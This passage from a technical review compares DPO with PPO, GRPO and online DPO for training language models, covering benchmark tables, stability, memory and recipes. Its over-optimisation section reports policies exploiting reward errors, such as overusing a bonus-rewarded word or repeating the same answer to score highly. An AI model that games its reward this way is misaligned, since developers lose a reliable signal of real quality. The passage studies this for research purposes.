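$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)^2$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the answer's probability raised to the power of one over its length. If the sum for the two answers falls, the penalty pushes it back up, mostly by raising the least likely tokens. Im and colleagues motivate this as a way to keep the pair's total probability constant, so that unseen answers don't gain probability by accident.

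That is only loosely true with length normalisation. Suppose two 200-token answers both start with an average token probability of 0.6, and training raises the preferred answer's average to 0.62 and lowers the other's to 0.58. The penalty is zero, yet the preferred answer has become about 700 times more likely. The penalty limits changes in the average token probability, which is probably why it reduces the influence of extreme tokens.

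N-DPO's implicit reward was at least as accurate as DPO's across datasets. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Im and colleagues report relative gains of more than 20% on AlpacaEval 2 and more than 9% on general benchmarks.

*Se-DPO* (2026) instead learns how much credit each token should receive. The top fifth of tokens by credit early in training overlapped by only 33.6% with the top fifth at the end. Token weights fixed at the start would therefore miss many tokens that matter later.

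Developers also use implicit rewards to score unfinished answers, for example after each step of a proof. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out that training fits only the total for the complete answer. If a two-step answer should score 3, steps worth 1 and 2 fit as well as steps worth 5 and −2, so the score after the first step could be 1 or 5. The paper proposes learning the values of partial answers directly.

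## DPO against PPO on chat, safety and code benchmarks

A more accurate reward is useful only if it leads to better answers. Since 2023, several teams have trained policies with DPO and with PPO or another reinforcement learning algorithm, and compared their answers. DPO produced better answers in the first comparison, but PPO did better in the next ones. Later experiments suggest that the choice of loss matters less than whether the training answers come from the current policy.

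### 2023: DPO against lightly tuned PPO

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the most controlled one, GPT-2-large continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier both labelled the preference pairs and served as the true reward. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every KL divergence from the reference policy, even when PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores.

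A weak reward model can't explain that last result, because this version of PPO had no learned reward model. DPO got a higher true reward than PPO at the same KL divergence, so PPO had not found the best policy at that divergence.

In a comparison on summarizing Reddit posts, DPO and PPO both started from the same 6-billion-parameter model, GPT-J. GPT-4, acting as the judge, preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time. When people compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summary in 58% of cases. GPT-4 made the same comparison and chose DPO's summary in 54% of cases when its instructions also included conciseness as a criterion, but in only 47% when they did not.

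The dialogue experiment provides little evidence about PPO, because Rafailov and colleagues used a downloaded PPO model instead of training their own. They found no prompt or sampling temperature at which it beat the base Pythia-2.8B model. As a stand-in for PPO, they sampled 128 answers from a fine-tuned model and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well as this stand-in or better.

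### 2024: PPO with better settings

Xu and colleagues put much more work into PPO. They compared it with ordinary DPO and with an iterative version that samples new answers, labels them and makes the latest policy the reference for the next round. The dialogue and safety results below are for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the code results are for Code Llama with 34 billion:

| Task and measure | Fine-tuned model | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
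|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF dialogue, score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| SafeRLHF, share of safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| SafeRLHF, helpfulness | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS, introductory programming problems | 38.6% | not run | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests, competition problems | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

In dialogue comparisons judged by GPT-4, PPO's answers beat DPO's in 42% of cases and lost in 30%, with the rest tied. PPO's lead over iterative DPO was smaller, with 36% wins and 28% losses.

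DPO's low helpfulness on SafeRLHF comes partly from how the team filtered the data. Starting from a model fine-tuned on general instructions, DPO produced safe answers only 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning that model on the dataset's safe answers first raised the figure to 71.8%. Dropping pairs with two unsafe answers raised it to 80.8%, and dropping pairs with two safe answers raised it to 95.8%. But the last step also cut helpfulness from +2.46 to −2.86, because the model learns from those pairs which of two safe answers is more helpful. PPO produced safe answers 99.5% of the time without the extra fine-tuning.

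On code, PPO didn't need a reward model because test cases showed whether a program worked. DPO needs pairs, so for CodeContests the team paired correct and incorrect programs from the dataset. After one pass through these pairs, the DPO model wrote meaningless fragments and solved no problems. For APPS, iterative DPO sampled five programs per problem. If none of them worked, as could happen on hard problems, the team used a correct solution from the dataset as the preferred answer.

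Three settings made a large difference to PPO. The first, advantage normalisation, rescales the estimates of how much better each answer was than expected. The second is a larger batch, and the third lets the reference policy slowly follow the trained one. The table adds them one at a time:

| PPO version | HH-RLHF score | APPS, introductory problems |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% |
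| With advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% |
| With a larger batch as well | 0.716 | 42.3% |
| With a moving reference policy as well | 0.718 | 44.4% |

Without these settings, PPO would have cut the fine-tuned model's APPS score by more than half. On dialogue, even the simplest version of PPO beat DPO by a wide margin, so tuning explains little of PPO's lead there.

The Tulu 2.5 experiments of 2024 varied the data, the algorithm and the reward model separately. Across 14 preference datasets, diverse synthetic data with separate ratings for different aspects of an answer worked best. Larger reward models also helped. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, puts the gain from better preference data at up to 8% and the gain from replacing DPO with PPO at up to 2.5%. The experiments support the conclusion that improving the data helps more than changing the algorithm. They give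 less support to the survey's stronger conclusion that DPO can match PPO if the data are good, because PPO led across varied datasets.

The early results therefore differ for at least two reasons. First, PPO's performance depends heavily on settings that Rafailov and colleagues did not explore as fully, and their dialogue experiment had no properly trained PPO model. Second, a stronger reward model helps PPO but not ordinary DPO, unless developers also use it to label DPO's pairs.

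### Fresh answers without a change of loss

Many newer comparisons replace PPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a simpler algorithm without a critic. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If four answers to a maths problem get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25. GRPO then makes the correct answer more likely with a weight of 0.75 and each wrong answer less likely with a weight of 0.25.

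The clearest test of fresh answers is Meta's *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the DPO loss and changed only how often the model that generates the answers received the latest weights. That model kept its starting weights throughout in offline DPO, received new weights every few steps in semi-online DPO, and received them after every step in online DPO.

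The team ran the experiment on maths problems, where a program checked the final answer, and on ordinary chat prompts, where an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the answers. All versions used the same checker or reward model, so offline DPO was not short of information about which answers were good. The last row shows how much of the gap between offline DPO and GRPO online DPO closed. GPT-4o judged the two chat benchmarks:

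| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 59.1 | 54.3 |
| Share of the gap closed | 114% | 133% | 85% | 119% | 76% |

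Training DPO online, on fresh answers, closed at least three quarters of its gap with GRPO on every benchmark, and online DPO overtook GRPO on three of the five. Their differences on maths are within the margin of error. On Arena-Hard, the winner depends on the judge, and online DPO led by 60.1 to 55.0 with an older version of GPT-4.

Training can use answers generated by an older copy of the policy. On maths, updating the generating model every 100 steps worked as well as updating it at every step. On chat, training was too unstable at that interval, but intervals of 5 and 10 steps kept most of the gain.

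Lanchantin and colleagues also tried to make DPO more like GRPO by pairing every correct answer in a group with every incorrect one. Neither this nor adding the GRPO loss to the DPO loss made a substantial difference, which is further evidence that the loss was not the main cause of the gap.

*Humanline* (2025) reports a matching result from the reverse experiment, in which PPO restricted to a fixed set of answers performs about as well as offline DPO. It also cites earlier work as evidence that online DPO closes much, but not all, of the gap with PPO. In Xu and colleagues' dialogue experiment, for example, iterative DPO closed 63% of the gap. They ran only a few rounds, whereas Lanchantin and colleagues could refresh the answers at every step. That may also be why online DPO improved maths scores while iterative DPO failed on code, although the tasks and the preferred answers differed too.

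Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, compared DPO, PPO and GRPO with the same prompts and the same external reward model. They trained four versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each of which had first gone through a short round of supervised fine-tuning. They also trained versions that write out their reasoning before answering. Averaged over the four models, the scores were:

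| Training | Three chat benchmarks, direct answers | Three chat benchmarks, reasoning first | All seven benchmarks, direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 13.7 | 17.7 | 31.4 |
| DPO | 21.4 | 26.1 | 35.7 |
| PPO | 29.4 | 32.9 | 39.3 |
| GRPO | 32.7 | 38.3 | 41.1 |

The amount of sampling can't explain why DPO came last. The DPO runs used eight answers to each of 7,560 prompts, about 60,000, and the PPO and GRPO runs generated about the same number. But the DPO answers all came from the initial model, while PPO and GRPO sampled theirs from the policy as it improved. The experiment had no online DPO run, so it doesn't show how much of the gap would have closed if DPO had also trained on answers from the improving policy.

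Old answers were an even greater disadvantage when the starting model was poor. Bhaskar and colleagues also trained the base models without fine-tuning them first. Llama's chat average started at −28.4. DPO raised it only to −24.0, while PPO raised it to 7.3 and GRPO to 9.8. If nearly all of a model's answers are bad, the preferred answer in a pair is usually bad too.

### Penalties that give the methods different targets

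None of these experiments tests the equivalence theorem directly, because the theorem requires both methods to have the same $\beta$ and the same reference policy. Bhaskar and colleagues set DPO's $\beta$ to 0.1 and the KL coefficient of PPO and GRPO to 0.001. The reinforcement learning runs could therefore move much further from the reference policy, which may explain some of their advantage.

Moving the reference policy also changes the target. Suppose two answers start out equally likely, their rewards differ by 1 and $\beta$ is 1. The best policy gives the better answer a probability of 0.731. If developers then make this policy the new reference and train again, the odds rise by another factor of $e$. After four such rounds the probability is 0.982, the same as after one round with $\beta = 0.25$. In general, $k$ complete rounds have the same target as a single round with

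$$\beta_{\text{effective}} = \frac{\beta}{k}$$

Xu and colleagues replaced the reference policy after each iteration of DPO, and in some of Lanchantin and colleagues' runs the reference changed along with the model that generates the answers. Updating the reference weakens the penalty for moving away from the original model, so part of the gain from iterative DPO may come from this weaker penalty rather than from fresh answers. The moving reference in Xu and colleagues' best version of PPO loosens the penalty in a similar way.

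DPO and reinforcement learning also differ on tasks with checkable answers. A correct answer always beats an incorrect one, so the DPO loss has no minimum, as with pairs that have only one label. Reinforcement learning has a finite target if it uses a KL penalty and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Online DPO and GRPO therefore do not share an optimum, even when they reach the same accuracy on maths.

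### Rankings that change with the task and the model

Google ran the largest comparison, *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025). It used 17 algorithms to train 2-billion-parameter models on Reddit summaries and HH-RLHF dialogue, in more than 3,500 runs. Each algorithm had the same tuning budget of three values for each of three settings.

The best group contained online DPO, IPO, GRPO, REINFORCE and best-of-N cloning, but not PPO. REINFORCE is a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that raises the probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its reward, and best-of-N cloning imitates the best of several sampled answers. The result is evidence against PPO in particular, not against reinforcement learning with a reward model, since REINFORCE and GRPO did well. Spangher and colleagues suspect that PPO restrains the policy twice, by limiting each update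 and by penalising distance from the reference policy.

The experiment can't reliably tell the leading methods apart. The judge, a 7-billion-parameter model, was about 70% accurate and compared 200 answers per method. If its errors are random, a method that truly wins 70% of comparisons appears to win 58%, and one that wins 60% appears to win 54%. The standard error is about 3.5 points, so the experiment can easily miss a real difference of 10 points.

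Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using the same code for every method. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 49.1% of the test problems after offline DPO, 54.4% after training to imitate the dataset's solutions, and 58.0% after SGRPO, a version of GRPO. The 0.5-billion-parameter model did slightly better with offline DPO (34.0%) than with SGRPO (32.5%). Li did not run online methods such as SGRPO on the two larger models, so the study shows an advantage for online training at only one model size.

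That advantage also disappeared on MATH, a harder set of problems that the models were not trained on. SGRPO came fourth of five methods there, and all five were within 0.54 points of each other. Li concludes that the algorithm matters most where the score depends on writing the answer in the right format. For example, one of the larger models, with 3 billion parameters, scored 10.7% before training under strict format rules and 62.9% under looser ones.

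Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 other losses, five times each, and none of the others was significantly better than DPO. SimPO was 11.5 points worse than DPO at this size, but at 7 billion parameters it was the best offline method, scoring 85.8% to DPO's 83.9%. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* recommends SimPO as the default for most developers, but Li's results suggest testing it on the intended model first.

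Two other comparisons from 2026 found almost no difference between DPO and reinforcement learning, but under conditions that would make a difference hard to see. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026), the starting model already solved 94.0% of GSM8K. It scored 94.2% after DPO and 93.7% after online GRPO. On AIME26, a set of 30 competition problems, GRPO solved only two more than DPO, six compared with four.

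*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compares DPO, PPO and GRPO on SmolLM-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. PPO had the highest average score on SmolLM and the lowest on Llama. No method moved either model's average by more than 0.15 points from its starting value of 4.84 for SmolLM or 6.33 for Llama. Because all three methods barely changed the models, the similar results are not evidence that the methods are equivalent.

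### Stability

DPO has a reputation for stability, and Rafailov and colleagues got good results with almost no tuning. Online DPO is less stable, as Lanchantin and colleagues often saw runs diverge suddenly. They found that increasing epsilon, a constant in the Adam optimiser, made this less frequent.

Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size plus epsilon, so small gradients still produce full-sized steps. If a gradient is steady at $10^{-6}$ and epsilon is $10^{-8}$, the step is 99% of the learning rate. With an epsilon of $10^{-4}$, it is about 1%. DPO's gradients shrink once the policy separates most pairs, and Adam can then turn mostly noisy gradients into large updates unless epsilon is larger.

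On maths, keeping the reference policy fixed and training faster made online DPO's answers more likely to suddenly become very short and less accurate. Dividing the loss by answer length made GRPO less stable. In Spangher and colleagues' experiments, most algorithms did best at the lowest learning rate tested, $10^{-7}$. On one task, DPO did best with the smallest KL weight tested, and on the other two it did best with the largest.

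PPO can still fail to improve a model. When Bhaskar and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B without fine-tuning it first, PPO lowered the model's chat average from −19.8 to −22.0, while DPO raised it to 0.9 and GRPO to 23.5. The same PPO settings had worked on the base version of Llama.

Li's repeated runs don't show that online training is less consistent than DPO. At 1.5 billion parameters, the standard deviation across three random seeds was 0.57 points for SGRPO and 0.61 for DPO. A separate set of five DPO runs at the same size had a standard deviation of 2.27 points, larger than many of the differences papers report between methods. Li also found a software bug that had made offline runs with different seeds identical. After fixing it, Li repeated runs at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but the spread at 7 billion remains unknown. Other teams using the same software may have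 underestimated their variation.

### Memory and running time

Dropping the critic removes most of PPO's extra memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) counts four models in memory for PPO, three for online DPO and two each for GRPO and offline DPO. The count of two for GRPO holds when a program checks the answers, and a reward model would add a third. With the same memory per model as in the earlier estimate for PPO and DPO, the totals for 7-billion-parameter models are:

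| Method | Trained models | Frozen models | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2 | 2 | 280 GB |
| GRPO or online DPO with a reward model | 1 | 2 | 154 GB |
| GRPO with a program that checks answers | 1 | 1 | 140 GB |
| Offline DPO | 1 | 1 | 140 GB |

These totals leave out the memory for processing the answers. Online DPO needs less of this memory than GRPO because each update uses two answers per prompt instead of a whole group.

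Generating answers during training still takes time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* estimates that PPO costs 4 to 8 times as much to train as DPO. In the Tulu 3 team's runs, it cost 14 times as much. The ratio depends on how long the answers are and how well the software generates them in parallel. Semi-online training allows more parallel generation. If the generating model receives new weights only every ten steps, it can write the answers for all ten steps at once.

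### Over-optimisation in both routes

A policy over-optimises when its score on the learned reward keeps rising while the real quality of its answers stalls or falls. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can still over-optimise. Rafailov and colleagues saw a slight decline in performance late in their dialogue training and asked whether over-optimisation was the cause. Huang and colleagues found clearer evidence in a summarisation experiment, where extra passes through the data sharply lowered DPO's win rate.

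In reinforcement learning, a policy can quickly learn to exploit an error in the reward model. Bhaskar and colleagues introduced one by adding a bonus of half a standard deviation to the reward of any answer containing the word "absolutely". The policy that answered directly used the word in 3% of its answers at the start, 19% after 70 training steps and 95% after 100. The policy that reasoned first used it in 96% by step 70.

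In Bhaskar and colleagues' ordinary runs, stronger optimisation also made models worse at following simple instructions. On IFEval, which tests instructions such as avoiding commas, the average over the four models that answered directly was 57.4% after fine-tuning and stayed there after DPO. It fell to 53.6% after PPO and 49.9% after GRPO, the methods that gained the most on chat. They attribute the drop to the reward model, which is poor at detecting whether an answer follows such instructions. DPO may have avoided the drop only because it changed the policy less.

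The same thing happens when online DPO relies on a reward model. In Lanchantin and colleagues' chat experiment, answers grew longer during training because the reward model scored longer answers higher. Training only on chat also cut accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. A model trained on both chat and maths avoided this loss, scoring 57.3% on Math500 and 65.6% on AlpacaEval 2. Spangher and colleagues found that some policies earned high rewards by giving the same answer repeatedly, a problem that can be detected from win rates but not from reward curves.

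Adding correction terms to the DPO loss has had modest effects so far. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) adds terms to online DPO to address corrupted labels, over-optimisation and long answers. The reference policy had a length-corrected win rate of 4.92%, and plain online DPO had 6.58%. Adding only the over-optimisation term to online DPO gave a slightly lower rate of 6.23%, while adding all three terms gave 7.87%.

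### What published recipes use

Many developers now combine DPO with reinforcement learning. The Tulu 3 recipe, for example, uses supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Its DPO stage also gets some of the benefit of fresh answers without online training. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* describes how developers can generate a batch of answers with the current model before DPO starts and mix the resulting pairs with older data, which avoids calling a judge during training.

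Meta also trained its Llama 3 models on preferences in repeated rounds, with later rounds using answers from newer versions of the model. Bhaskar and colleagues describe this process as combining iterative preference optimisation with rejection sampling, which keeps only the best of several sampled answers for fine-tuning. DeepSeek instead used GRPO at scale to train R1 on both checkable tasks and ordinary requests.

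According to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), earlier models mostly used PPO or DPO to improve helpfulness, safety and instruction following, while newer reasoning models increasingly use reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The newer models also train on long chains of reasoning, search and tool use. On tasks with checkable rewards, a program that checks answers replaces the reward model, so the errors either method makes in learning human preferences don't matter. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends GRPO for maths and code, DPO for style and safety when computing power is limited, and PPO when quality matters more than cost.

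Lanchantin and colleagues' results offer a reason to put preference training first. They used online DPO for two stages, one on chat and one on maths, and tried both orders:

| Order of training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, then maths | 54.7 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Maths, then chat | 33.3 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

Training the model on chat after maths erased all its gains in maths, but training it on maths after chat kept its chat scores high. Both stages used the same loss, so the result is a reason to train on checkable tasks last, whichever algorithm developers use for each stage.
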